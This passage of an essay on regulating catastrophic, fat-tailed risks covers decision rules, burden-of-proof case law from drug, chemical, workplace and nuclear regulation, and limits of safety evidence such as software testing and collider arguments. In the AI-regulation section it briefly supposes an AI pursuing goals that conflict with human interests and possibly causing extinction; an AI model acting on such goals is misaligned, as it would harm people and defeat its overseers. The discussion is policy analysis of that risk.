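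An arbitrary threshold can still be useful, as somewhat arbitrary speed limits are. If a regulator announces the threshold in advance, neither side can choose one to suit its case. But when the possible loss has no clear limit, neither does the harm that a badly placed threshold could allow. A regulator could reduce that danger by using the threshold only to decide which risks need a full analysis, and by fully analyzing any risk of irreversible global harm, regardless of the threshold, if someone can describe a credible way for it to happen.

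### Cost-benefit analysis or maximin for AI

Phillips-Robins and the law professor Matthew Tokson both want governments to take catastrophic risks from artificial intelligence seriously, but they recommend different rules. Phillips-Robins rejects the idea that some probabilities are too uncertain to use. Officials have to choose some policy, even if it is to do nothing, and every choice implies a judgement about the odds. If the regulator wants the greatest expected benefit, approving the project implies a judgement that the average loss from the accident is below 600,000.

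He supports this with a Dutch book argument. Someone who would pay 40 cents for a ticket worth $1 if an accident happens, and 70 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't, would pay $1.10 for a guaranteed $1. Only people whose betting odds obey the laws of probability can avoid such losses. Sunstein answers that choices may reveal a person's beliefs without showing that those beliefs are trustworthy. He observes that his two dogs also make choices about cars and strangers that imply probabilities, but they can still face real uncertainty.

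Phillips-Robins also argues that maximin gives too little guidance. No available policy can remove all chance of a terrible pandemic, so the worst case is the same under each. His alternative, cost-benefit analysis with written reasons beside the numbers, lets officials compare partial safeguards and notice when the result depends heavily on one doubtful number. But a persuasive explanation can make a poor estimate look better supported than it is.

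In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, Tokson (2024) replies to two computer scientists who argued that governments should not restrict AI on the basis of extinction risks that nobody can quantify. He considers AI a prime example of a technology to which maximin should apply, because its development is uncertain and many experts think it could be catastrophic. He cites a survey that, by his account, found that most AI experts put the chance of human extinction or something equivalent at 10% or more. He supported SB 1047, a California bill that would have required basic safety measures from developers of the most capable models.

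But Tokson also argues that people can roughly estimate the risk. They can estimate how likely developers are to build AI that exceeds human abilities in general, how likely that AI is to pursue goals that conflict with human interests, and how likely that conflict is to end in extinction, then multiply the probabilities. He suggests looking for evidence in past progress in AI, existing systems that behaved in unintended ways, and species humans have driven to extinction. He accepts that these comparisons are imperfect. The comparisons leave a lot of room for judgement, and multiplying the estimates is valid only if each one assumes that the earlier steps have happened.

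If these estimates are good enough to act on, Tokson doesn't need maximin. In the project example, raising the accident's probability from 1 in 10,000 to 10% lowers the break-even loss from 600,000 to 600. Every loss in the experts' range is then far above break-even, so ordinary expected value rejects the project. If the estimates are not good enough, maximin still doesn't lead naturally to the modest requirements that Tokson supported. A catastrophe would remain possible under those requirements, so a strict follower of maximin would look for a policy that prevented it, perhaps a ban. Steel's principle of proportional precaution supports the modest requirements better, as does a cost-benefit analysis that includes the tail.

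Phillips-Robins has the better argument about method, because regulators usually choose among safeguards that reduce a risk without eliminating it. Tokson is right that officials should not wait for a precise probability before they act. He also accepts that regulation could be unjustified if the estimated loss of innovation outweighs the harms prevented, so the two approaches are closer than they appear.

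Neither approach assigns the burden of proof. Two careful analysts could study the project, add reasons to their numbers as Phillips-Robins recommends, and still disagree, with one putting the average loss at 400,000 and the other at 2 million. If the regulator can't tell which is right, whether the project goes ahead depends on which side the law requires to prove its case.

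## How agencies and courts have assigned the burden

Lawmakers have assigned the burden of proof differently depending on the danger, and judges have had to decide what happens when nobody can meet it. Drug companies must show that a product is safe before selling it, but American workplace regulators must show that a chemical is dangerous before restricting it. Environmental review laws only require officials to study a danger before accepting it, so disputes under those laws are often about which unlikely, extreme outcomes the study can leave out.

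### Approval before sale

American drug law shows how much can depend on what happens when a regulator does nothing. Congress first required companies to submit evidence of safety in 1938, after an untested liquid medicine, Elixir Sulfanilamide, killed about 100 people. Under that law, a company could start selling its drug if the FDA didn't object within a fixed period, usually 60 days. In 1960 and 1961, the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey kept the sedative thalidomide off the market by repeatedly finding the application incomplete, which restarted the review period each time. Thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children in other countries. The 1962 law that required proof of effectiveness also ended automatic approval, so a new drug now stays off the market until the FDA approves it.

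A company seeking FDA approval for a drug has the burden of proof throughout, and the FDA must refuse an application that lacks enough information to show whether the drug is safe. But the company doesn't have to exclude every rare harm, which no trial of a few thousand people could do. This works because drugs harm patients one at a time. Each extra patient adds evidence, and the FDA can withdraw a drug if a pattern of harm appears. Regulators can't gather evidence this way about a single accident that could affect everyone at once, so a developer with the same burden might never be able to meet it.

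The European Union's 2006 chemicals regulation, REACH, also puts a burden on companies, under the heading "no data, no market". Before REACH, about 100,000 chemicals that had been on sale by 1981 could stay on sale with little or no safety testing. A company must now register any chemical it makes or imports in quantities of a tonne or more a year, and it must supply more data for larger quantities.

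Registration is much less demanding than drug approval. The European Chemicals Agency checks that every registration is complete, but examines the quality of the data in only some of them. The company mainly has a burden of production, which is a duty to put evidence forward. Who bears the burden of persuasion, or burden of proof in the strict sense, depends on the chemical. For certain very hazardous substances, companies need permission, and must show either that they control the risk adequately or that the benefits outweigh it and no suitable alternative exists. To restrict other chemicals, the authorities must show that the risk is unacceptable, so a chemical with complete data and an uncertain risk can stay on sale.

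### The benzene case

American workplace law puts the burden on the regulator. The leading decision is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Industrial Union Department, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980). The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had cut the legal limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. Benzene causes leukemia at high exposures, but there was little evidence about exposures below 10 parts per million. One study found three leukemia deaths among 594 workers, when 0.2 were expected. The researchers did not consider this proof, partly because all three workers had probably handled other suspect chemicals.

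OSHA's policy was to presume that no level of a carcinogen is safe unless industry proves otherwise, and to set the limit as low as industry could manage. It did not estimate the risk at 10 parts per million. An industry witness calculated that the new limit would prevent at most two cancer deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. OSHA refused to rely on this calculation but offered none of its own. It expected the new limit to require $266 million in equipment, up to $205 million in first-year operating costs and about $34 million a year after that.

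The Court struck down the limit. Justice Stevens, writing for himself and two other justices on this point, said that OSHA had to show it was "at least more likely than not" that long-term exposure to 10 parts per million presented a significant risk. He noted that some other laws on toxic substances make industry prove safety, and inferred that Congress had wanted the usual rule here, that whoever proposes a regulation must justify it.

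Stevens did not set an exact threshold for a significant risk. He thought a 1 in a billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water was clearly too small, but said a reasonable person might well act on a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying from regularly breathing gasoline vapour. OSHA could rely on cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them, and did not need anything close to scientific certainty.

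By that measure, OSHA might have won with the industry's own calculation. Two deaths every six years would be 15 deaths over a 45-year working life, or a risk of 1 in 2,000 for each of the 30,000 workers. That is half the 1-in-1,000 risk in Stevens's example, but he did not treat his example as a minimum. OSHA lost because it had made industry prove safety and had not found that the existing risk was significant.

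Justice Marshall, dissenting with three others, warned that science often can't measure a risk well enough for a regulator to call it significant. He wrote that the plurality's approach would place the burden of medical uncertainty on workers, the people the law was meant to protect. The old limit stayed in force for several more years. By the time of the D.C. Circuit's *In re United Steelworkers of America, AFL-CIO-CLC*, another benzene case, nobody disputed that the chemical posed significant health risks. OSHA adopted the limit of 1 part per million in 1987, after estimating the risk.

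The benzene test is especially hard to apply when scientists disagree about which model is right. Suppose they think a chemical has a 10% chance of killing 1 worker in 50 and a 90% chance of being harmless. The average risk is 1 in 500, twice the level in Stevens's gasoline example. If a court accepts that average as the risk, the regulator can act. But if the regulator must show that the chemical is probably dangerous, it will lose, because the chemical is probably harmless. Stevens's opinion doesn't settle which approach is right, although its allowance for cautious assumptions helps the regulator. For a fat-tailed risk, the second approach would ignore the tail whenever the model that includes it is less than 50% likely to be right.

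A regulator that can't prove a significant risk might still be able to gather evidence. Stevens suggested that OSHA could require monitoring and medical tests even below its exposure limit, to check whether the limit was low enough. OSHA had found too little evidence of significant risk in cottonseed mills to justify lower dust limits there, but in 1987 the D.C. Circuit let the agency require medical tests for the workers. According to a brief by the U.S. Department of Justice, medical experts had unanimously recommended the tests, partly to find out how large the risk was. Monitoring works for an illness that develops in some workers before others, but it may give no warning of a sudden catastrophe.

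In a 1981 case about cotton dust, the U.S. Supreme Court held that once OSHA has proved a significant risk, it does not also have to show that the benefits of an exposure limit justify its costs. The finding of significant risk can therefore matter more than any later calculation of how much harm a rule would prevent.

### Precaution without proof of harm

European courts also put the burden on the regulator when it wants to ban a product already on sale, but they have accepted weaker evidence. In 1998 the EU banned virginiamycin, an antibiotic farmers added to feed to make livestock grow faster. Officials feared that bacteria would become resistant to it in animals and then spread to people. The EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition had advised that the drug posed no immediate risk to public health in Denmark, which had raised the concern. Pfizer, the only manufacturer, challenged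 the ban in court.

In *Pfizer Animal Health v. Council* (2002), the EU's Court of First Instance upheld the ban. It held that officials can't demand that a product carry no risk at all, and can't rely on a purely hypothetical risk, which it described as conjecture that hasn't been scientifically verified. But they can act before a danger is fully proven if the available scientific data adequately support it. They must assess the evidence as thoroughly as they can and give scientific reasons if they reject their experts' advice.

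An EU regulator could therefore probably restrict the chemical with a 10% chance of being dangerous, as long as data support the model in which it is dangerous. The test suits fat-tailed risks better than the benzene test does because it requires evidence of a danger but doesn't require the danger to be more likely than not. It also excludes invented threats. But it gives officials little guidance on how much precaution to take, and the Pfizer judges left them wide discretion over that choice.

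### Counting a nuclear disaster as zero

The National Environmental Policy Act, which took effect in 1970, requires U.S. agencies to study the environmental effects of major actions, but not to choose the safest option. Courts check whether the agency took a "hard look" at the effects and whether its conclusions were arbitrary, so an agency that has studied a danger properly can still accept it.

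In *Baltimore Gas & Electric Company v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court reviewed a Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) rule requiring its licensing boards to assume that buried radioactive waste would never leak once a repository had been sealed. The NRC had no repository to study, and admitted that water might enter one through a geological fault, a meteor strike or human digging. But it thought the waste would probably stay contained, and it did not let the boards reconsider the question for each reactor.

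The Court upheld this "zero release" assumption by 8 votes to 0, for three reasons. The NRC had adopted the assumption only for licensing individual reactors. It was also one figure in a table that overstated other releases, for example by assuming that all the radioactive gases in the fuel would escape before the repository was sealed. And the Court thought judges should defer most to an agency when it makes predictions at the frontiers of science.

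The Nuclear Regulatory Commission based its estimate on the outcome it thought most likely, which can be very different from the average outcome. If a repository has a 95% chance of never leaking and a 5% chance of causing $20 billion of damage, the most likely damage is zero but the average is $1 billion. Overstating other releases makes up for ignoring the possible leak only if the overstatement is at least as large as the average damage left out. When the tail is fat, an agency may have no reliable way to check whether it is.

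The decision did not let the NRC ignore the uncertainty. Its staff had modelled what would happen if a repository failed, and concluded that the consequences of "all but the most improbable events" would be small. The agency had disclosed these studies, and the challengers had not seriously disputed that zero release was more likely than not. But for a fat-tailed risk, the most improbable events may account for most of the average damage. Phillips-Robins observes that the Court has allowed agencies, in some circumstances, to round small and uncertain risks of disaster down to zero.

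### When an agency must study the consequences

Almost thirty years later, the United States still had no repository. In 2010 the NRC found that one would be available "when necessary", and that plants could safely keep used fuel on site for sixty years after their licences expired. Most of this fuel sits in deep pools of water and can catch fire if exposed to air. The NRC had studied the probability of such a fire and found it very low, but had not studied how much harm a fire would do.

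The D.C. Circuit threw out both findings in *State of New York v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2012). It held that an agency can ignore the consequences of a harm only if the harm is so "remote and speculative" that its probability is effectively zero. Otherwise the agency must consider probability and consequences together. The suing states wanted any probability above zero to trigger a full environmental impact statement, but the court rejected that rule because the expected harm can still be insignificant if the probability is small enough.

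The 2012 ruling is compatible with the Supreme Court's 1983 decision because the NRC had modelled the consequences of a leak in the earlier case, but had left out the consequences of a fire in the later one. The NRC had also not examined the consequences of never building a repository. The court said in 2012 that a "reasonable assurance" of getting a repository fell far short of showing that failure was remote.

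The NRC argued that past leaks from some pools had done negligible harm to health. The court replied that the agency had not ruled out conditions at particular sites, or even luck, as the reason. It also refused to accept the NRC's inspection programme as proof that future leaks would do no harm.

The NRC stopped issuing final reactor licences for about two years while it carried out a new study, but existing reactors kept running. The interim rule therefore favoured opponents of new licences but not opponents of existing reactors.

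The new study still left out part of the tail. It estimated the harm from pool fires using data from two sites, with about 300 and 860 people per square mile. The two sites covered population densities only up to the 90th percentile, although the NRC admitted that an accident could do more harm at a more densely populated site. The study's earthquake data covered only about 70% of reactor sites. In the D.C. Circuit's *State of New York v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2016), the states argued that the NRC should have used assumptions cautious enough to cover every site.

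The court agreed that the study did not strictly set an upper bound on the harm, but upheld it. The NRC had explained which conditions could make other sites more or less dangerous, and opponents could still ask for an exception when a particular plant sought a licence. The NRC kept the burden of persuasion, but because it had produced an adequate general study, opponents now had the burden of producing evidence that a particular site was different.

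The 2016 decision also showed that an agency doesn't always have to calculate a probability. The court accepted the NRC's verbal discussion of how likely the country was to go without a repository, because the challengers had not shown how the agency could calculate this. It also let the NRC assume that people would continue to guard the fuel forever. The agency acknowledged that a failure to do so would be "catastrophic" but considered it "remote". Although the 2012 decision makes it hard for an agency to ignore a catastrophe, an agency can still use a reasoned judgement that nobody can test to set one aside under the 2016 decision.

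### Harm with an uncertain price

An agency can also leave extreme damages out of its analysis by deciding that a harm is too uncertain to value in dollars. In 2006 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration set fuel economy standards for light trucks, including many SUVs. It put dollar values on several benefits of using less fuel, but not on the reduction in carbon emissions, because published estimates of that value varied widely. Its cost-benefit analysis therefore counted the reduction as worth nothing.

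In *Center for Biological Diversity v. NHTSA* (2008), the Ninth Circuit held that the agency had acted arbitrarily by valuing reductions in carbon emissions at zero. The wide range of estimates did not justify a value outside that range, especially when the agency had priced other uncertain benefits. The court sent the standards back to the agency. Similar disputes later arose over the social cost of carbon.

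In the fuel economy case, the agency had to justify its figure, but the decision did not require it to include a fat tail. An agency can avoid the same mistake by using the lowest published estimate. The decision also gives less protection when an agency believes that zero is the most likely outcome. The Supreme Court accepted a value of zero on roughly that basis in 1983, although the average harm from a failed repository could have been well above zero.

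### The rise and fall of worst-case analysis

For eight years, U.S. agencies had an explicit duty to analyse worst cases. The Council on Environmental Quality, a White House office that oversaw environmental reviews, created the duty in its 1978 regulations. An agency that lacked information essential to its choice generally had to obtain it. If the cost was exorbitant or nobody knew how to obtain the information, the agency had to weigh the need for the project against the possible harm. To go ahead, it then had to publish a worst-case analysis and indicate how likely the worst case was.

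The agency therefore had to produce the analysis, but nobody had to prove the project was safe. The agency could approve the project once it had disclosed the danger, even if the evidence was inconclusive and the worst case was terrible.

Courts enforced the duty to analyse worst cases. *Sierra Club v. Sigler* (1983) concerned a plan to bring oil supertankers into Galveston Bay, Texas. A federal appeals court ruled that the Army Corps of Engineers had to analyse what would happen if a tanker lost its entire cargo there. Another appeals court required a worst-case analysis of herbicide spraying on federal forest land in Oregon, even though the agency in charge considered the herbicides safe.

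The oil spill had a natural worst case, because a tanker can't spill more oil than it carries. Other dangers have no obvious limit, so opponents of a project can always suggest something slightly worse. If a loss has no upper limit, it has no worst case to analyse. Under the rule, agencies also had to indicate how likely the worst case was, which they often don't know.

The Council replaced the rule in 1986, arguing that it had encouraged speculation. Agencies that couldn't obtain relevant information now had to say what was missing and why it mattered, summarise the credible scientific evidence, and evaluate the likely effects using generally accepted methods. They still had to consider unlikely catastrophes, as long as the analysis rested on credible scientific evidence rather than pure conjecture. This resembles the test the European court applied to virginiamycin, except that the American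 rule governed only what agencies had to study.

The Supreme Court considered the Council on Environmental Quality's decision to stop requiring worst-case analyses in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989). The Forest Service had approved a ski resort in Washington State without a worst-case analysis of its effect on a herd of mule deer. The Ninth Circuit thought the National Environmental Policy Act itself required one, regardless of the new regulations. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, holding that the Council on Environmental Quality had good reason to change its rule and that the Act prohibits agencies from making uninformed decisions but does not prohibit unwise ones.

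The 1986 approach lasted in some form until 2025. In January 2025, the executive order that disbanded the working group on the social cost of carbon also directed the Council to propose rescinding its regulations. The Council removed them all, effective April 2025, leaving each agency to follow the statute and its own procedures. No government-wide regulation now governs how agencies study a catastrophe that is improbable but scientifically credible.

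Part of the duty survives in court decisions. The D.C. Circuit's 2012 ruling based its requirement to consider both probability and consequences on the statute and earlier cases, so removing the regulations did not overturn it. But in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), a case about a railway in Utah, the Supreme Court told judges to defer substantially to agencies on the scope and detail of environmental reviews. An agency is now more likely to win in court if it studies a catastrophe briefly than if it leaves it out.

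### Cost-benefit guidance

Agencies that write major regulations must also follow Circular A-4, the White House budget office's guide to cost-benefit analysis, which assigns a burden of proof indirectly. An agency that proposes a costly safeguard has to show that the benefits justify the costs, but an agency that ignores a catastrophic risk usually doesn't have to submit an analysis. So if officials can't estimate how much a safeguard would reduce the risk, the lack of evidence tends to count against the safeguard.

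In 2022 Phillips-Robins proposed adding his advice about qualitative reasons and an instruction to look for fat tails to the circular. Because this would not help with risks on which agencies had proposed nothing, he also proposed an executive order requiring each relevant agency to publish an annual plan, with expert estimates of the catastrophic risks in its area and proposals for reducing them.

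The Biden administration revised the circular in November 2023, replacing the standard discount rates of 3% and 7% with a rate of 2% for most purposes and giving agencies a way to account for risk aversion. Lower rates give much more weight to distant harm. A loss of $1 trillion in 100 years has a present value of about $1.2 billion at 7%, $52 billion at 3% and $138 billion at 2%.

In January 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14192 directed the budget office to revoke the 2023 revision of Circular A-4 and reinstate the 2003 version. That version has no separate section on catastrophic risk, but some of its general advice applies. Agencies should report expected values along with ranges, and formally analyze uncertainty for rules with annual effects of $1 billion or more. If scientists can't supply probabilities, an agency can describe several scenarios without them. It can also use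 break-even analysis.

Under the 2003 version, analysts should generally assume that society is risk-neutral, so that only the expected loss counts, and explain any other assumption. They can still include a fat tail in the expected loss, but they must justify giving extra weight to avoiding the worst outcomes.

### One project under different rules

These rules would treat the project discussed under decision rules very differently. The project has a 1 in 10,000 chance of an accident and is worth allowing if that accident would cost less than $600 billion on average, but experts' estimates of the cost range from $100 billion to $100 trillion. This example assumes that a loss above $600 billion also counts as a significant risk.

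| Rule | Who must show what | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before sale | The developer must show that the loss would be below $600 billion | The project can't start |
| Registration with data | The developer must supply the required data | The project can start once the data are complete |
| Proof of a significant risk | The regulator must show that a loss above $600 billion is more likely than not | The project can start |
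| Precaution based on scientific data | The regulator must show that data support the danger | The regulator may block the project |
| Environmental review since 2012 | The agency must study the consequences, because 1 in 10,000 is not effectively zero | The agency may approve the project after the study |
| The worst-case rule of 1978 | The agency must describe the $100 trillion loss and its likelihood | The agency may approve the project after the analysis |
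| No omitted harm at zero | The agency must justify a value above zero | The result depends on the value chosen |

Only the first rule would reliably stop the project. The two rules on environmental review would make the danger public, which might change the decision, but an agency could still accept the danger. Under the last rule, an agency could approve the project by using the lowest estimate of the loss.

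In *Probabilities Behaving Badly* (2003), the law professor Daniel Farber argued that complex systems, including ecosystems, often follow power laws, so regulators who expect a bell curve will underestimate extreme outcomes. If he is right, a rule that works well for ordinary pollution can fail badly for a danger that spreads through a whole system.

The law does not consistently place the heaviest burden of proof on activities with the fattest-tailed risks. Drug companies must prove their products safe, although the harm from most drugs is fairly easy to measure, while agencies can approve projects whose dangers are much harder to measure after studying those dangers. Some hazardous industries do need prior approval, such as nuclear power, where a reactor operator must satisfy the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) that the public will be adequately protected. But for decades the NRC could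 license reactors on the assumption that someone would eventually build a repository for their waste.

The benzene rule is easier to defend when regulators can correct a mistake. OSHA eventually gathered enough evidence to lower the limit, although some workers may have died because of the delay. When similar evidence might come only from an irreversible global accident, the European test is a better minimum because it lets a regulator act on credible evidence before the harm is probable. Requiring the developer to prove safety would give more protection, but it could become a permanent ban if no evidence the developer could feasibly gather would be enough.

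## What evidence can bound a catastrophic risk

Whether a duty to prove safety amounts to a ban depends on what a developer could show. The expected loss from an accident is its probability multiplied by the average damage if it happens, so the developer needs evidence about both. The project discussed under decision rules is worth $60 million before counting an accident that might cost anywhere from $100 billion to $100 trillion. If the developer showed that the chance of an accident was below 1 in a billion, the project would be worth allowing for any loss up to $60 quadrillion, 600 times the highest estimate. If the developer could only show that the chance was below 1 in a million, the break-even loss would be $60 trillion, which is within the experts' range, so the dispute would continue.

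Even the one-in-a-billion result relies on the experts' upper figure. If the damage has no limit, a limit on its probability does not limit the expected loss. For example, damage with a tail exponent of 1 or below has an infinite average, so even a one-in-a-billion chance of it makes the expected loss infinite. A limit on damage is more useful, because a probability can't exceed 1. If a barrier kept the loss below $60 million, the regulator could allow the project even if the accident were certain. But most of the evidence developers can offer concerns probability.

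### Testing without a failure

Suppose a system has the same chance $p$ of failing in every trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of $N$ trials without a failure is $(1-p)^N$. The 95% upper limit on $p$ is the value at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^N = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{N} \approx \frac{3}{N}$$

A study in which 3,000 people used a drug and none died gives an upper limit of about 1 in 1,000 on the risk of death. Lowering that limit to 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 users without a death.

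For very rare failures, the rule requires an impossible amount of testing. A common requirement for civil aircraft is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. This requirement is not excessive. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) noted in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met it would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft may have many critical systems. Proving by tests alone that a system meets the requirement would take 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years. Even with 1,000 copies running side by side, it would take 340 years.

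*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993), considers a requirement ten times stricter, a 1-in-a-billion chance of failure in a ten-hour flight. A single copy of the software that just met this requirement would run for 1.14 million years on average before its first failure.

One way to shorten the testing needed to show that software meets a failure-rate target is to fix each bug as it appears, track how fast the failure rate falls, and extrapolate. Butler and Finelli did this for six experimental programs and estimated that the last bug engineers would have to find to reach the target would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years to appear, depending on the program. Progress slows because the bugs that cause frequent failures are found first. In some large systems, according to Littlewood and Strigini,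 about a third of the faults caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so a clean record from before the repair is weaker evidence about the system after it.

The other method is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the majority decide each output. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, they found far more shared failures than independence would produce. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder to handle, so when one version fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too. Testing can't easily rule out shared failures. If they occurred once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would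 probably reveal none, and engineers who then assumed independence could overstate the system's reliability several hundredfold.

Littlewood and Strigini also calculated what a clean test should lead someone to believe. For an observer who starts with no knowledge of the failure rate, the chance that a system survives another $t$ hours after $t_0$ hours without failure is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

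After 1,000 hours without a failure, the system has an even chance of lasting another 1,000, but only about a 0.1% chance of lasting another million. Anyone confident that it will last the million hours must have been nearly as confident before the test. In Weitzman's terms, that confidence has to come from the prior knowledge $k$, because the observations $n$ cannot provide it.

That prior confidence needs support of its own. A company might cite its record of ten reliable systems out of ten, but by the rule Littlewood and Strigini use, the next system still has a 1 in 12 chance of falling short. A mathematical proof that the program is correct can contain a mistake, and it applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may not match the real ones. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related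 electronic systems, highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software while recognising that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

Some software is extremely reliable, but people learn this by running many copies for years. The Bell system's telephone switches reportedly stayed within a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. Learning this way is acceptable for a telephone company, but not for a developer whose first failure might be a global catastrophe.

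### The collider argument

A physical argument can sometimes replace tests if the same process already occurs in nature. Before the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva began colliding protons, some people feared that it would create microscopic black holes that might swallow the Earth. Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, answered with a series of arguments. The collider could make black holes only if space had extra dimensions of a particular kind, which most physicists considered unlikely. Standard theory predicts that any black holes it did make would evaporate in roughly $10^{-27}$ seconds. Giddings and Mangano then supposed that this prediction was wrong and asked what stable black holes would do.

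Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, strike the Earth with collision energies above 100 trillion electronvolts, while the Large Hadron Collider's maximum is 14 trillion. Cosmic rays have therefore been making anything the collider can make for billions of years. But a black hole made by a cosmic ray would be moving so fast that it might pass straight through the planet, whereas one made by the collider might be slow enough to stay. An electrically charged black hole would stop inside the Earth in either case, so the Earth's survival is evidence that charged black holes are harmless, but it is little evidence that neutral ones are.

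For neutral black holes, Giddings and Mangano used evidence from white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop such black holes. They assumed the fastest possible growth inside the Earth and the slowest possible growth inside a star. The outcome depends on the distance at which gravity changes from its extra-dimensional form to its ordinary one. If that distance is below about 20 nanometres, a black hole would need longer than the natural life of the solar system to grow dangerous. If it is above about 1.5 nanometres, cosmic rays would have produced black holes that destroyed white dwarfs, but astronomers observe white dwarfs more than a billion years old. The two ranges overlap, so they leave no dangerous case. Giddings and Mangano concluded that there was "no risk of any significance whatsoever".

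This argument does not reduce the worst-case damage, which is still the loss of the Earth. It also covers only collisions like those that occur in nature and effects that astronomers would notice. When physicists proposed a collider with an energy of 100 trillion electronvolts, Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016) carried out a new analysis in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production*, and they included ways of producing black holes that earlier work had not considered.

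### The chance that the argument is wrong

Physicists have not published a probability for a black-hole disaster at the collider, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), but Mangano spoke at a conference of odds below $10^{-40}$. A number that small describes the risk only if the reasoning behind it is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, therefore counted the risk that remains if the reasoning fails. If $f$ is the chance that the argument is flawed, $r$ is the risk when it is sound and $s$ is the risk when it is flawed, then

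$$\text{total risk} = (1-f)\,r + f\,s$$

Suppose a safety report puts the risk at one in a billion. The report has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw, and if it does, the risk of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000. Then

$$\text{total risk} = 0.999 \times 10^{-9} + 10^{-3} \times 10^{-3} \approx 1.001 \times 10^{-6}$$

The risk is just over one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure of one in a billion, and nearly all of it comes from the possible flaw. If the reported figure were $10^{-40}$, the risk would still be one in a million. For the $60 million project, using the corrected risk lowers the break-even loss from $60 quadrillion to $60 trillion, back inside the range that the experts dispute.

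A 1 in 1,000 chance that an argument is flawed is not a pessimistic estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as papers in leading journals. An argument can fail in its theory, its model or its calculations. Lord Kelvin put the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years because nobody yet knew about radioactive decay, which heats the planet. The designers of Castle Bravo, an American nuclear test in 1954, predicted 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they left the contribution of lithium-7 out of their model. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric.

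Doubts about an argument can lower a moderate risk estimate as easily as raise it, but if the reported risk is one in a billion, almost any alternative is higher. One objection to the formula is that it would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that nobody has described how it could, so not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to cause a disaster. They also apply the formula to their own paper. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and readers should accept safety reports at face value, a reported risk of one in a billion becomes about one in 10 million.

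The hardest number to estimate is the risk if the safety argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues supposed that society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the collider. With 6.5 billion people alive, that limits the total risk to about 1.5 in 10 million. If the safety argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the risk given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought this too bold to assume without further argument.

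That criticism of the collider's safety case seems too harsh. A mistake in the white-dwarf calculation would not mean that extra dimensions exist or that black holes fail to evaporate, so the other layers would still give protection. Ord and colleagues praised the collider study for layering its arguments. If three independent arguments each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, the chance that all three were wrong would be one in a billion. But arguments can share mistakes, as versions of a program do, and a 1 in 100,000 chance of an error common to all three would be 10,000 times the chance that they failed separately. A developer therefore gains more from adding an argument that uses different data and theory, checked by different people, than from making the first argument's estimate more precise.

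### A record of survival

The Earth has lasted about 4.5 billion years. If each year counts as a trial, the $3/N$ rule limits the risk of natural destruction to about 1 in 1.5 billion a year. This limit may be too low, because observers can only look back from a planet that has survived. Imagine a million planets in a universe where disasters destroy 999 out of every 1,000 before intelligent life appears. The inhabitants of the remaining 1,000 would all find an unbroken record of survival, just as they would in a universe where planets were perfectly safe. If observers are certain to see such a record whatever the risk, they can't infer the risk from it. Philosophers dispute whether this removes all the evidence. Some think that existing at all is a reason to believe in a safe universe, because a safe universe would contain more observers.

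The problem affected an earlier collider, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven. Some people feared that it would produce strange matter, a hypothetical substance that might convert the whole Earth into more of itself. One influential analysis used cosmic-ray collisions and the survival of stars to put an upper bound on the risk of 2 in a billion per year. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* argued that the bounds for this collider were not small given the scale of the catastrophe. With 6.5 billion people alive, a risk of 2 in a billion would mean 13 expected deaths a year, without counting future generations.

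The collider had been running for about five years when Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, pointed out that the safety argument had ignored observer selection. They proposed correcting for it using the date the Earth formed, about 9 billion years after the Big Bang. If disasters destroyed planets often, most observers should live on planets that formed early, so Earth's late formation suggests that disasters are rare. They concluded that natural events destroy a planet like Earth less than once in a billion years on average. Nature produces the relevant collisions at least 1,000 times as often as the collider, so they put the collider's risk below one in a trillion a year.

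*Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* replied that their reasoning contained a fundamental error, and that the Earth's date of formation provides no evidence about the rate of catastrophes. The Brookhaven case illustrates the flawed-argument formula well, since experts missed a gap in the original argument for years and then disputed the repair.

Observer selection is much less of a problem when the evidence comes from disasters that people could have survived. People on Earth would have survived the destruction of a distant white dwarf and could have noticed it, so the survival of white dwarfs is better evidence than the survival of the Earth. Similarly, if a theory predicts many accidents that kill thousands for every one that kills everybody, historians can check whether the smaller accidents happened as often as predicted.

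### Why clean AI tests prove less

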